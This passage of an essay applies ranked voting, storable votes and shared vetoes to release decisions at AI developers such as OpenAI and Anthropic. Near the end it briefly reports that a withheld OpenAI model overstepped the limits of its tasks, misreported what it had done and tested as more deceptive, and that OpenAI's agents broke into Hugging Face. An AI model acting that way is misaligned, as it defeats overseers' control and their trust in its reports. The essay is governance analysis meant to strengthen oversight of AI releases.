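In the Henganofi district in 1964, a candidate named Bono led with 8,028 first choices, nearly all from his own region. Ugi was third of five with 3,295. As the other three candidates were eliminated, Ugi gained about 5,300 votes and Bono only 271, so Ugi won.

Some rivals campaigned together, and in one district the leaders of previously hostile clans traded second choices. By 1972, lower preferences decided 70% of seats. In 16% of seats, the candidate with the most first choices lost. That figure may understate the rule's effect, since the rule can change how candidates campaign without changing who wins.

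After 1975, voters in Papua New Guinea no longer ranked candidates, and each seat went to whoever got the most votes. Some candidates then had more to gain from keeping opponents' supporters away from the polls than from courting them, and violence increased, according to ACE Project's *Electoral Incentives for Inter-Ethnic Accommodation*. In 1992, almost half the members of parliament won with less than 20% of the vote, and one won with 6.3%.

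The country became independent in the same year, so this before-and-after comparison is less convincing than it looks. In *The merits of Neo-Downsian modeling of the alternative vote* (2007), Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman, the most persistent critics of Horowitz's proposal, link the return of tribal fighting to the end of colonial policing. They attribute the tiny winning shares mainly to the number of clans and the lack of strong national parties. The reports of candidates asking rivals' supporters for second choices are good evidence that the rule changed campaigning, but much weaker evidence that it prevented fighting.

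Papua New Guinea also had thousands of small groups, none of which could win alone, whereas a company with two large camps is more like Fiji.

### Fiji's experiment

In 1997 Fiji became the first country to adopt the alternative vote for its national legislature specifically to manage ethnic conflict. About 52% of its people were indigenous Fijians and 44% were of Indian descent. Horowitz had given evidence to the commission that recommended the system. Voters of all groups filled 25 of the 71 seats, and the other 46 were reserved for particular ethnic groups.

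In the first election, in May 1999, the prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, and the main Indian opposition leader, Jai Ram Reddy, ran together in support of the new constitution. They lost badly. The Labor Party, backed mostly by Indians, won 37 seats, although under 2% of indigenous Fijians had made it their first choice. Its leader, Mahendra Chaudhry, became the country's first Indian prime minister and appointed a cabinet made up mostly of indigenous Fijians. Horowitz called the election a success for vote pooling.

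In *Does the Alternative Vote Foster Moderation in Ethnically Divided Societies?*, Fraenkel and Grofman (2006) examined where Labor's winning votes came from. About 92% of voters had ticked a single party and let its officials fill in the rest of the ranking. In five seats, Labor owed its majority to a hardline indigenous Fijian party that opposed the new constitution. That party had ranked Labor next to last and the prime minister's party last, so its votes crossed the ethnic divide without anyone compromising on an ethnic question.

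A year later, indigenous extremists led by George Speight overthrew the government. The election of 2001 brought a hardline indigenous party to power, and Speight won a seat from his prison cell. The parties that Fraenkel and Grofman classed as moderate did badly both times:

| Election | Moderates' share of first choices | Seats won, out of 71 | Seats in exact proportion to votes |
|---|---|---|---|
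| 1999 | 48.7% | 23 | 35 |
| 2001 | 21.3% | 3 | 15 |

They concluded that moderates would have done better under proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their votes. That seems right if people had voted the same way. But parties would have campaigned differently under another rule, and Horowitz worried that politicians who need only their own group's votes have little reason to stay moderate.

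Whether moderates won in 1999 also depends on who counts as moderate. Fraenkel and Grofman classed Labor as the radical Indian party, partly because Chaudhry had demanded more reserved seats for Indians. But Chaudhry had also signed the final constitutional proposal, and the party campaigned mainly on living standards. If Labor counts as moderate, moderates won in 1999, though their victory didn't last. The 2001 result is harder to dispute, and Horowitz later accepted that it hadn't favored moderates.

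He blamed the way Fiji had applied his idea, arguing that too many seats were reserved and the open districts weren't mixed enough. Fraenkel and Grofman replied that about 70% of the votes transferred in the open seats in 1999 had crossed ethnic lines. The problem was that half of all transfers that year went from moderate parties to radical ones, and only 15% went the other way.

### The argument over the model

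The two critics had already shown how this could happen in *A neo-Downsian model of the alternative vote* (2004). Their model places four parties on a line, in the order radical Indian, moderate Indian, moderate Fijian and radical Fijian, and voters prefer parties closer to their own position.

In one of their examples, the radical Fijian party has 40 first choices, the moderate Fijian party 20, the moderate Indian party 30 and the radical Indian party 10. The radical Indian party drops out first, and its votes bring the moderate Indian party to 40. The moderate Fijian party is now last with 20, and its voters prefer the radical Fijian party to the moderate Indian party. So the radical Fijian party wins 60 to 40, even though the moderate Fijian party would have beaten any of its rivals one on one.

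Fraenkel and Grofman proved that this can't happen in their model if moderates outnumber radicals within each group. But then most people are already moderate, regardless of the voting rule. When radicals are the majority in both groups, a moderate can still win, but only narrowly. In another of their examples with 100 voters, the moderate wins but would lose if one voter swapped their second and third choices.

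Horowitz replied in 2004 and 2006, and again in *Where have all the parties gone?* (2007). According to Fraenkel and Grofman, he argued in the first two replies that real voters are far less hardline than the two of them had assumed, and that many will rank the other group's moderates above their own group's radicals. He also thought that voters act strategically, and he said he had never claimed that the alternative vote always helps moderates, only that divided countries should "follow the odds".

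Strategic voting could have changed the result of the release committee election in case two. If three of the 30 safety supporters had ranked the moderate first, the safety candidate would have come last with 27 votes to the moderate's 29, and the moderate would then have beaten the hardliner 56 to 44. Those three voters would have given up nothing, because their own candidate was going to lose to the hardliner anyway. But they would have had to know that before the vote, and to accept that the best way to help their cause was to rank another candidate first.

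Neither side can settle this with a model, because they disagree about how willing voters are to support candidates from the other camp. Fraenkel and Grofman point out that Horowitz himself once suggested making second and third choices compulsory, in case voters were reluctant.

### Evidence from other places

Northern Ireland offers a test with a related system, the single transferable vote, in which voters also rank candidates but each district elects several members. *The single transferable vote and ethnic conflict* (2014) reports that almost no votes transferred between unionist and nationalist parties before the peace agreement of 1998. Between 1998 and 2007, when a moderate unionist party had no candidates left in the count, an average of 32% of its votes went to the moderate nationalists, compared with 13% in the other direction. Since the voting system was much the same before and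 after the agreement, the peace probably made voters more willing to support parties across the divide, and the voting system probably didn't bring about the peace.

Even then, most results don't depend on lower-ranked choices. Quinlan and colleagues (2022), in *The transfers game*, studied elections in Ireland, Malta, Northern Ireland and Scotland and found that transfers decided roughly one winner in ten. When transfers did decide a winner, they tended to help smaller and moderate parties.

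The broadest comparison, Coakley and Fraenkel's *The Ethnic Implications of Preferential Voting* (2017), covers seven deeply divided places that had used ranked ballots: Northern Ireland, Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Estonia, Sri Lanka, Bosnia-Herzegovina and Southern Rhodesia. Coakley and Fraenkel found little support for the claim that ranking encourages moderate parties. Ranking may help them where districts elect few members, voters must rank the candidates and parties can fill in the rankings, but they warned that such elaborate systems may simply favor large parties or give erratic results. Fraenkel had argued against the idea for years, but the study covers many more elections than the dispute over Fiji did.

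Reilly later turned to more stable countries, arguing in *Centripetalism and electoral moderation in established democracies* (2018) that Australia's long experience and recent local reforms in the United States support the moderating claim. In 1990, when Australia's Labor government was heading for defeat, Prime Minister Bob Hawke went on the radio to ask supporters of the Greens and the Australian Democrats for their second choices, and offered them concessions on the environment. Labor received about two-thirds of those parties' transferred votes and stayed in power with less than 40% of first choices.

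That is vote pooling as Horowitz described it, but among people who were never close to civil war. Others doubt that the ballots keep Australian politics moderate. Atkinson and Ganz, in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, see little evidence that Australia is more moderate than other democracies. Campbell Sharman, a specialist on Australian politics, told Fraenkel and Grofman that what moderation there is comes from the country's federal system and strong upper house.

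Reilly (2020), in *Cross-Ethnic Voting*, also argued that voting across ethnic lines is more common than critics believe. This may well be true, but in Fiji hardliners won even when votes crossed ethnic lines. There is good evidence that ranked ballots lead candidates to seek support from their rivals' voters, but much less evidence that moderates then win.

### Would it work in an AI company?

The alternative vote can moderate a conflict only if several things are true:

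1. Leaders can lose office.
2. No camp can win alone.
3. Some members rank candidates across the divide.
4. Moderates survive the early rounds.
5. No outsider can overrule the result.

Staff at AI developers rarely elect anyone, so their leaders have little reason to fear losing a vote. The 2023 staff letter at OpenAI was a kind of informal vote, but employees could only sign it or not, with no way to indicate a second choice.

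Staff elections do have a precedent, though. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, although the shareholders' side can choose the chair, who breaks ties. An AI developer could let staff elect the chair of a release committee for two years at a time. But if the chief executive still set the chair's pay and decided on promotions, the chair would have a reason to please the chief executive as well as the voters.

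In a company-wide vote, the capabilities camp could probably win alone. At OpenAI, only about 4% of staff worked on long-term safety in late 2023. If four voters in a hundred support the safety candidate, their second choices change the result only when the other two candidates are fewer than four votes apart.

A company could instead give the vote to a smaller, more balanced body. But whoever chose its members would have a lot of influence over the result, as politicians do when they draw their own districts. Reserving seats for each camp would also mean labeling employees as safety or capabilities people, which could make a dormant faultline official. One advantage of a secret ranked ballot over reserved seats is that it needs no labels.

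Employees are probably more willing than voters in Fiji or Northern Ireland to rank candidates from the other camp. They have worked with the candidates, they can change their minds when a test result surprises them, and their conflict has no history of violence. A product engineer might rank a sensible safety researcher second. But nobody has published data on this from any AI developer, and a team that feels cheated, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did by 2024, may not want to rank any manager.

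It's less certain that moderates would survive the count. They are most likely to be eliminated early when a company has just split over something, which is when it needs them most. Comparing candidates in pairs would mostly solve this, and a company could easily adopt this method because it can choose a counting rule without amending a constitution.

The biggest obstacle is that someone else can overrule the result. If staff elected the chair of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, for example, the chief executive could still go ahead without the group. Even a board's formal decision may not last. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, but he soon returned as chief executive. Fiji's voters chose a government in 1999, and armed men overthrew it a year later. An elected release chair would need written authority that executives couldn't withdraw after losing an argument.

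The alternative vote therefore suits a small committee with a mixed membership and binding powers. Without those powers, an election might make factional conflict worse, because staff would campaign against each other for a post with no power to decide anything.

### Saving votes for the launch that matters most

The alternative vote also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. A product manager who slightly prefers to launch in June counts as much as a researcher who thinks the launch could kill people. In 2005, the economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes as a remedy. A committee that faces several yes-or-no decisions gives each member a stock of votes. Members can spread them evenly or save them for the decisions they care about most, and the side with more votes wins each decision.

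Suppose a release committee has five capabilities members and four safety members, and it must decide on launches A, B and C. The capabilities camp values each launch at 20 units. The safety camp expects a loss of 10 units from A, 10 from B and 60 from C. Under ordinary majority voting, all three launches go ahead by five votes to four.

Each member now has three votes to divide among the three launches. The capabilities members each cast one vote for every launch, giving each launch five votes. The safety members let A and B pass and cast all 12 of their votes against C, blocking it 12 to 5.

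| | All three launches | A and B only |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities camp | +60 | +40 |
| Safety camp | −80 | −20 |
| Total | −20 | +20 |

The capabilities camp loses one launch, but both camps together are better off by their own estimates. The capabilities camp also has a reason to talk to the safety camp before the vote. It might offer to fix whatever is wrong with C if that frees up some of those 12 votes.

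This can work even when the minority is much smaller than the majority. If the majority spreads its votes evenly over three launches and the minority saves all its votes for one, the minority casts three votes per member on that launch against the majority's one. On a committee of nine, three members can then block a launch by nine votes to six, but two would lose by seven votes to six.

Storable votes are partly a game of bluff, because the capabilities camp can fight back if it guesses the plan. It could put 13 of its 15 votes on C and win. That would leave it only two votes for A and B, and the safety camp might block both if it had guessed this move.

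People seem to use pooled votes well enough. In laboratory experiments that Casella published with Andrew Gelman and Thomas Palfrey in 2006, participants didn't follow the best strategy, but their groups still got close to the gains that theory predicted. In a later study with Palfrey and Raymond Riezman, minorities won some of the decisions they cared about most, and the groups as a whole lost little or even gained. However, the participants were playing for modest sums, while a losing faction at an AI developer might believe that the winners were endangering the world.

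A stock of votes can run out. If launches B and C were both dangerous, the four safety members could cast six votes on each and still beat five. If all three were dangerous, they would have only four votes for each and would lose every time. A manager who sets the schedule could also exploit the rule by proposing an alarming launch that the company never meant to carry out, so that the safety camp wastes votes on it. Storable votes are a sensible way to ration objections to ordinary risks, but a poor way to decide on a model that might cause a catastrophe, because the model is just as dangerous when its critics have run out of votes.

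### Rationing the word "severe"

A simpler way to learn how strongly people feel is to ask them, but a camp that wants to win will always claim to feel very strongly. In 2007, the economists Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed how linking many similar decisions can solve this problem. Each side reports how much it cares about each decision, but it must report each level of intensity only as often as everyone expects in advance.

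For example, both camps might agree that about one launch in five carries a severe risk. Over ten launches, the safety camp could rate exactly two as "severe". If it exaggerated the danger of a minor update, it would have one fewer warning left for a launch that really worried it. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that as the number of linked decisions grows, honest reporting becomes almost the best strategy, and the outcomes approach the best the group could reach if it knew everyone's true preferences.

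The number of decisions has to be large because luck matters in a short series. If the safety camp has two warnings for ten launches, and each launch independently has a 20% chance of being severe, the chance that more than two are severe is about 32%. On average, the camp would have no warning left for about 24% of the severe launches. With 20 warnings for 100 launches, that share falls to about 8%, but no developer releases 100 frontier models a year.

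The method also requires the expected frequency to be right. If models are becoming more capable every few months, the share of launches that are severe could rise from one in five this year to one in two next year, and a limit based on past launches would block justified warnings.

Pooled voting would work better for chip requests, which are frequent and usually less harmful to get wrong. If a team could mark only two of its ten requests as urgent, managers would have good reason to believe that those two were. They would also know when they were refusing one of the team's top priorities.

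As far as the public record shows, no frontier developer uses the alternative vote, storable votes or linked decisions to decide on releases or allocate computing power. The closest equivalent in ordinary business is cumulative voting, which lets shareholders in some companies put all their votes behind one candidate for the board.

A developer could test storable votes without giving up any control. For a year, members of its release committee could record how they would have spent their votes, while executives kept making the decisions. The company could then check whether the launches its safety staff feared most were the ones that went wrong.

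## Shared vetoes and joint sign-off on releases

A shared veto is a rule under which a decision needs the consent of each of two or more separate bodies or camps. A camp that is outvoted can still block any decision the rule covers. If a company requires both its head of product and its head of safety to sign off on every release, neither can launch a model over the other's objection.

A shared veto protects each camp, but unlike vote pooling, it gives neither camp a reason to seek support from the other's members. A capabilities candidate in a ranked election may need second-choice votes from dozens of safety staff, and so has to offer them something. A head of product who faces a veto needs only one signature. The two leaders can both be hardliners, and they can agree on a launch date while their teams still distrust each other.

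### Lijphart's case for guaranteed vetoes

Arend Lijphart, the best-known defender of vetoes in divided countries, developed his ideas by studying the Netherlands. In the first half of the 20th century, Dutch Catholics, Calvinists, socialists and liberals lived largely separate lives, with their own newspapers and associations, yet the country was peaceful and democratic. Lijphart credited cooperation among the groups' leaders for this. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he recommended a government that includes every major group, a veto for each group on vital matters, proportional shares of public jobs and money, and self-government in areas such as schooling.

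He thought a place in government wasn't enough, because the majority can outvote a minority's ministers too. Without a veto, a group can lose on the matters it cares about most, so it has little reason to accept the system.

Shared vetoes could let a minority block everything. Lijphart replied that a group that uses its veto freely can expect the others to retaliate with theirs. A group also feels safer when it knows it can stop a disaster, and leaders can see that constant deadlock would hurt everyone.

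Belgium fits this optimistic view. Three-quarters of either language group in parliament can suspend a bill they think would seriously damage relations between the communities. The bill then goes to the cabinet, which has equal numbers of French and Dutch speakers. Members of parliament have used this procedure only a few times since 1970.

Northern Ireland does not fit this account well. Any 30 of the assembly's 108 members could sign a petition requiring a measure to win support from both unionists and nationalists. Members did so more than 100 times between 2011 and 2016. In 2015 the largest unionist party, which had 38 seats and could therefore act alone, used the procedure to block same-sex marriage after a narrow majority had voted for it. Since 2022 the signatures have had to come from at least two parties.

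If a safety team at an AI company blocks a launch, managers may retaliate by refusing its next request for chips. Fear of deadlock is a weaker restraint on vetoes, because a researcher who thinks a launch could kill people may consider deadlock the best available result.

A veto also protects its holders whatever their aims. The American senator John C. Calhoun defended vetoes for regional minorities in the 1840s with the slave-owning South in mind, but the people enslaved there had no veto.

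### Do vetoes freeze the camps?

Critics such as Donald Horowitz argue that guaranteed vetoes preserve the divisions they are supposed to manage. Giving a group a veto requires deciding who belongs to it. Politicians whose careers depend on leading that group then have a reason to preserve it, and a leader who compromises may lose to a rival who promises not to.

Fixed shares of power can outlast the facts they were based on. Lebanon held its last census in 1932, yet it gave Christians six seats in parliament for every five Muslim seats until a 1989 agreement made the shares equal. Bosnia's constitution reserves its three-member presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this discriminated against two citizens, one Roma and one Jewish, who could not run.

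The Netherlands is evidence on the other side. Its camps began to dissolve in the 1960s as people left the churches, and Lijphart's system didn't prevent this. But the political philosopher Brian Barry doubted that religious differences had ever threatened Dutch democracy much. If he was right, the Dutch case is weak evidence of how vetoes affect camps that are really hostile.

A company can avoid much of this problem by attaching the veto to a job instead of a group, because nobody would have to decide who counts as a safety person. A release reviewer would have the veto only while in the post, and a capabilities researcher could hold the same post a year later.

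### Why the default matters more than the number of vetoes

Suppose capabilities-focused staff want to delay a launch by one month and safety-focused staff want to delay it by seven. Each camp's loss is the number of months between the actual delay and the one it wanted.

Under one possible rule, the launch goes ahead after one month unless both camps agree to a longer delay. The capabilities camp wants to launch after one month, so it refuses. The safety camp wants a longer delay, so its power to veto one is useless.

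Now suppose the company holds the model for 12 months unless both camps agree to release it sooner:

| Delay | Capabilities camp's loss | Safety camp's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0 | 6 |
| 2 months | 1 | 5 |
| 4 months | 3 | 3 |
| 7 months | 6 | 0 |
| 12 months (default) | 11 | 5 |

Any delay between two and seven months leaves both camps better off than the default, except that the safety camp only breaks even at exactly two months. Delays between seven and 12 months also beat the default, but both camps would rather have seven.

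Adding vetoes changes much less. If the legal team wants a three-month delay and also gets a veto, the launch still happens after one month under the first rule. The range of possible deals under the second rule stays the same, because the legal team also prefers all of them to a 12-month hold. A new veto holder who wanted a ten-month delay would rule out any deal shorter than eight months. In general, extra vetoes make it harder to move away from the default, whatever the default is.

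The 12-month hold gives both camps a veto, but it hurts the capabilities camp more than twice as much as the safety camp. If they split the gains from a deal equally, they will settle on seven months, which is what the safety camp wanted and leaves each camp five months better off than the 12-month default. The capabilities camp could do much better if it could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. It could propose slightly more than two months, which the safety camp would still prefer to the full hold.

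A longer hold can even weaken the safety camp. If the camp prefers a seven-month delay and the default is 13 months, refusing a deal would leave it six months from its preference, as far off as a launch after one month. This assumes the camp dislikes a delay that is too long as much as one that is too short. If it doesn't mind waiting, it can refuse anything under seven months.

The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal studied a real version of this problem in Oregon in the 1970s. School boards proposed budgets, and local voters accepted or rejected them. If voters kept rejecting them, spending fell back to a level set by an old formula, which in some districts was too low to keep the schools open. Romer and Rosenthal found signs that school boards in those districts could get larger budgets approved.

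OpenAI has adopted a hold by default for some of its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). When its monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue the activity, rather than on a worried employee who wants it stopped.

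### Who can block a release

OpenAI and Anthropic have several bodies that review releases, but only some of them can stop one:

| Body | Who chooses its members | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a designee | Advises |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Can block |
| OpenAI's earlier Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft | The two companies | Was supposed to approve major releases |
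| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not publicly clear | Approves, alongside the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Can block only a release that the company justifies partly by marginal risk |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only advise on a release, but it has more say over which models it reviews. When it is unclear whether a model falls under the company's Preparedness Framework, the group makes the final decision.

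The Safety and Security Committee is much stronger. It became an independent board committee in September 2024, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). A year later, OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission), which the nonprofit still controls. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on certain conditions.

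One condition of OpenAI's recapitalization was that its safety committee stay with the nonprofit. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that, on safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' gains.

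The California agreement also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If the committee doesn't act because it is busy, divided or uninformed, a model that needs its approval has to wait, but a model it only has the power to halt is released. The agreement left the details to a contract between the nonprofit and the company, so the wording of that contract matters a lot.

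The committee may also be less independent than its powers suggest. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board, but as of April 2026 every other member of the nonprofit's board sat on both, according to the New Yorker article quoted by Mowshowitz. Someone who had backed a launch as a director of the company might be reluctant to halt it as a director of the nonprofit. Delaware required that by late October 2026 at least one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board.

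It is hard to tell how the committee uses its power. In a November 2025 interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release. Even a complete list of vetoes might be misleading, because executives who expect a veto may not propose a launch.

OpenAI and Microsoft previously shared a veto through a joint board, which had members from both companies and was meant to approve powerful new models before either company deployed them. One advantage was that no single chief executive could replace all its members. But both companies wanted to sell products based on the same models, so neither was an obvious choice to argue for delay. OpenAI's current decision-making rules give this board no role.

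#### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves major training and deployment decisions and ensures that safety work has enough resources, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They could not tell from the company's policy whether the officer was mainly meant to make decisions or challenge them. This matters because someone responsible for getting models out on time is badly placed to object to a launch.

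The officer's independence also depends on who can remove them. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is one of Anthropic's co-founders and would be much harder to remove than an ordinary manager. A successor without a share in the founders' votes might find it harder to refuse the chief executive.

Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the chief executive and the officer told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust about a deployment decision before going ahead. The trust could object but had no right to stop the release. It later gained a true shared veto over marginal-risk arguments, but its strongest power over an ordinary release is still replacing directors, which is slow.

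### What twelve companies have promised

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published an assessment that scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

The companies did especially badly on internal audit. Internal auditors are employees who check whether the rest of a company follows its rules and whether the rules work, ideally without reporting to the managers they check. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero, and Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Most also lacked a board committee for AI risk. Nine scored 10% or less on this measure, while OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%.

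The scores of five leading developers show how uneven their safeguards were:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk committee on the board | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

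OpenAI had a board committee with strong powers but apparently no internal auditors to tell it whether employees had followed the rules. Anthropic scored 75% for external audit. It had promised roughly annual outside reviews of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures made its models safe.

These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. Some scores are also out of date. For example, Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, a gap that OpenAI narrowed in its November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research.

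Still, companies could make better promises. One that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. It would be hard to call those rules impractical, since its competitors have already written them.

### Two failed reviews and one shelved model

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India before the required safety review was complete. Sam Altman had briefed OpenAI's directors for many hours without telling them about it. According to the New Yorker, an employee pulled Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said it was "kind of completely ignored".

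The rule required the model to wait for approval, but Microsoft could run it without approval and nobody stopped the test, so the default in practice was release.

In the second case, Mira Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré. The journalist Keach Hagey had reported a year earlier that the model was GPT-4 Turbo, and that the company's top lawyer denied saying this when Murati checked with him.

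Altman has denied being dishonest in general, and he could easily have misremembered the lawyer's comment. But the review process shouldn't have depended on anyone's memory. The person who wanted to release the model was also reporting whether it needed approval. Murati found the problem only because she asked the lawyer herself.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, is a more encouraging example. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within the limits of its task and on telling users accurately what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it did worse than the previous model on two safety evaluations. The news came at an awkward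 time for OpenAI, which the article notes was holding its annual developer conference the next day.

The decision shows that safety tests can stop a valuable release at OpenAI. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) traces the decision to concerns that the company's researchers raised. It isn't publicly clear whether the committee threatened to block the launch or executives simply agreed with the researchers, so the decision can't be attributed to a shared veto.

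The circumstances also made caution easier than usual. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier, and Altman had just called for a slower pace of development. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product as well as a dangerous one. A harder test would be a model that customers love and a competitor is about to match, but that worries only the safety staff.

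### How vetoes fail, and what might help

#### Bypass

A veto is useless if someone can release a model without asking the reviewers. One remedy is to design the deployment software so that it won't run until the reviewers have entered their own authorization. The American military applies a similar principle to nuclear missiles, which no single officer can launch.

This would have been harder in India, because Microsoft could run OpenAI's models on its own servers. When a partner has a copy of the model, the developer also needs a contract with penalties large enough to deter a breach.

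Internal auditors could catch what a technical lock misses by regularly checking every model in use against a list of approvals. The reviewers should also report directly to the board. OpenAI's agreement with California entitles the committee's chair to all the safety information that the company's directors receive, but this wouldn't have helped with the India test because the directors hadn't been told about it either.

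#### Deadlock

Northern Ireland's government has two leaders, one unionist and one nationalist, and neither can stay in office without the other. Walkouts left Northern Ireland without a functioning government from 2017 to 2020 and again from 2022 to 2024. Civil servants kept public services running, but many important decisions had to wait.

If both camps must consent to restricting an AI model already in use, as well as to releasing a new one, the capabilities camp can keep a dangerous model running by refusing to sign the restrictions that safety staff want. This deadlock can be riskier than one over a new model, which stays unreleased. A sensible rule would therefore require two signatures to release a model but only one to pause it.

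The camps could still disagree indefinitely about when a pause should end. An expiry date would let the capabilities camp just wait, so it is better for the reviewers to state in writing, at the start, what evidence would persuade them to lift the pause. OpenAI took a step in this direction in August 2026, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the model's behavior and its safeguards.

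If the dispute is only about the release date, the company could use final-offer arbitration, which baseball teams and players use to settle salaries. Each camp proposes a date, and an outside expert must choose one of the two. Suppose the expert thinks releasing in four months is about right. If the capabilities camp proposes three months and the safety camp proposes seven, the expert picks three. The safety camp would have done better to propose four and a half. Since neither camp knows exactly what the expert thinks, both have a reason to be moderate. But this method suits ordinary launches better than ones that could be catastrophic, where a date that looks reasonable may still leave too little time to find a dangerous flaw.

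#### Capture through appointments

An executive who appoints every reviewer may not need to overrule any of them. Suppose three reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw, and any of them can block the release. If they judge independently, all three will miss the flaw only 12.5% of the time. If two of them follow the first, the flaw gets through 50% of the time, as often as it would with a single reviewer.

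The usual remedy is to have different people appoint the reviewers for fixed terms, and to allow their removal only for a stated cause. The terms also need to be fairly long. Members of OpenAI's advisory group serve one-year terms, so a member who wants another term has a reason not to object too often.

Reviewers also depend on the employees who run the tests and write the reports. In *OpenAI preparedness team* (August 2026), Constantin relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Whichever account is right, executives can make a committee much weaker without changing its formal powers by reorganizing the staff it relies on. Giving the committee its own budget and a few of its own technical experts would help.

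Independent outsiders, however, usually know less about the company and have fewer allies in it. This was one reason OpenAI's staff could reverse the board's decision to dismiss Altman in 2023.

#### Redefining what needs review

OpenAI requires a review of every new frontier model it plans to release publicly. Updates to an existing model need one only in certain cases, such as an unexpectedly significant increase in its capabilities. Reviewing every small fix would waste a lot of time, but the exemption also gives managers a reason to call a new model an update.

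Suppose a company reviews any update that raises a model's score on a test of dangerous skills by more than 5%. Ten updates of 4% each would all go unreviewed but together would raise the score by about 48%. The company can fix this by comparing each version with the last fully reviewed version instead of the one just before it. Letting the reviewers settle doubtful cases, as OpenAI does, also helps, provided executives can't overrule them.

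A company can also change the standard itself. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, find that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. Those limits are useful, but one careless competitor could still lower the standard for everyone.

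Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, just as its Astra model neared the highest level of cyber risk. The revision may be justified, since OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the rules before any model reached that level, and new dangers may well require stricter ones. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is changing its rules for good reasons or for convenience, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

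For its separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal obligations, OpenAI promises to present important changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to publish its reasons within 30 days of a change. That could be too late if the company has already released a model under the new rules. A stronger version would require OpenAI to publish its reasons before the change and to judge any model already under review by the stricter of the old and new rules.

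## Giving the same people both safety and product duties

A shared veto makes two people with opposed jobs agree before a launch. A company could instead use a cross-cutting mandate, which gives both jobs to the same person or team. There are four main ways to create one:

- Safety staff join a product team, go to its meetings and work to its deadlines, which managers usually call embedding.
- One manager answers for both goals, like OpenAI's vice president of research and safety.
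- Employees rotate, for example by spending six months of every two years on the other kind of work.
- Bonuses or promotions depend on safety results as well as launches.

In 2024, OpenAI spread the Superalignment team's work across other teams, which was similar to embedding. Such a move can strengthen safety work or end it, depending on what the safety researchers can still do in their new jobs.

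### Why shared duties might weaken the camps

The argument for cross-cutting mandates has three premises:

1. People who answer for both goals have an interest in both.
2. People with an interest in both goals are less loyal to either camp.
3. People who are less loyal to a camp make better decisions.

Sharing duties probably loosens people's loyalty to their camp a little, but it doesn't change how dangerous they believe a model is. If some of the people who worry most about safety also run launches, roles no longer line up with beliefs, which weakens the faultline between the camps.

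People who are less loyal to a safety or product camp should find it easier to share information and judge proposals on their merits. But a company without a safety camp may have nobody willing to spend a month looking for problems with a launch that everyone wants.

People also may not care about a goal just because it is in their job description. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a small AI startup that tried to share out its governance work. Jarvers, the company's AI governance officer, had been doing most of it alone. In November 2025, eight colleagues, nearly all engineers and developers, spent 90 minutes working out how to meet 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act.

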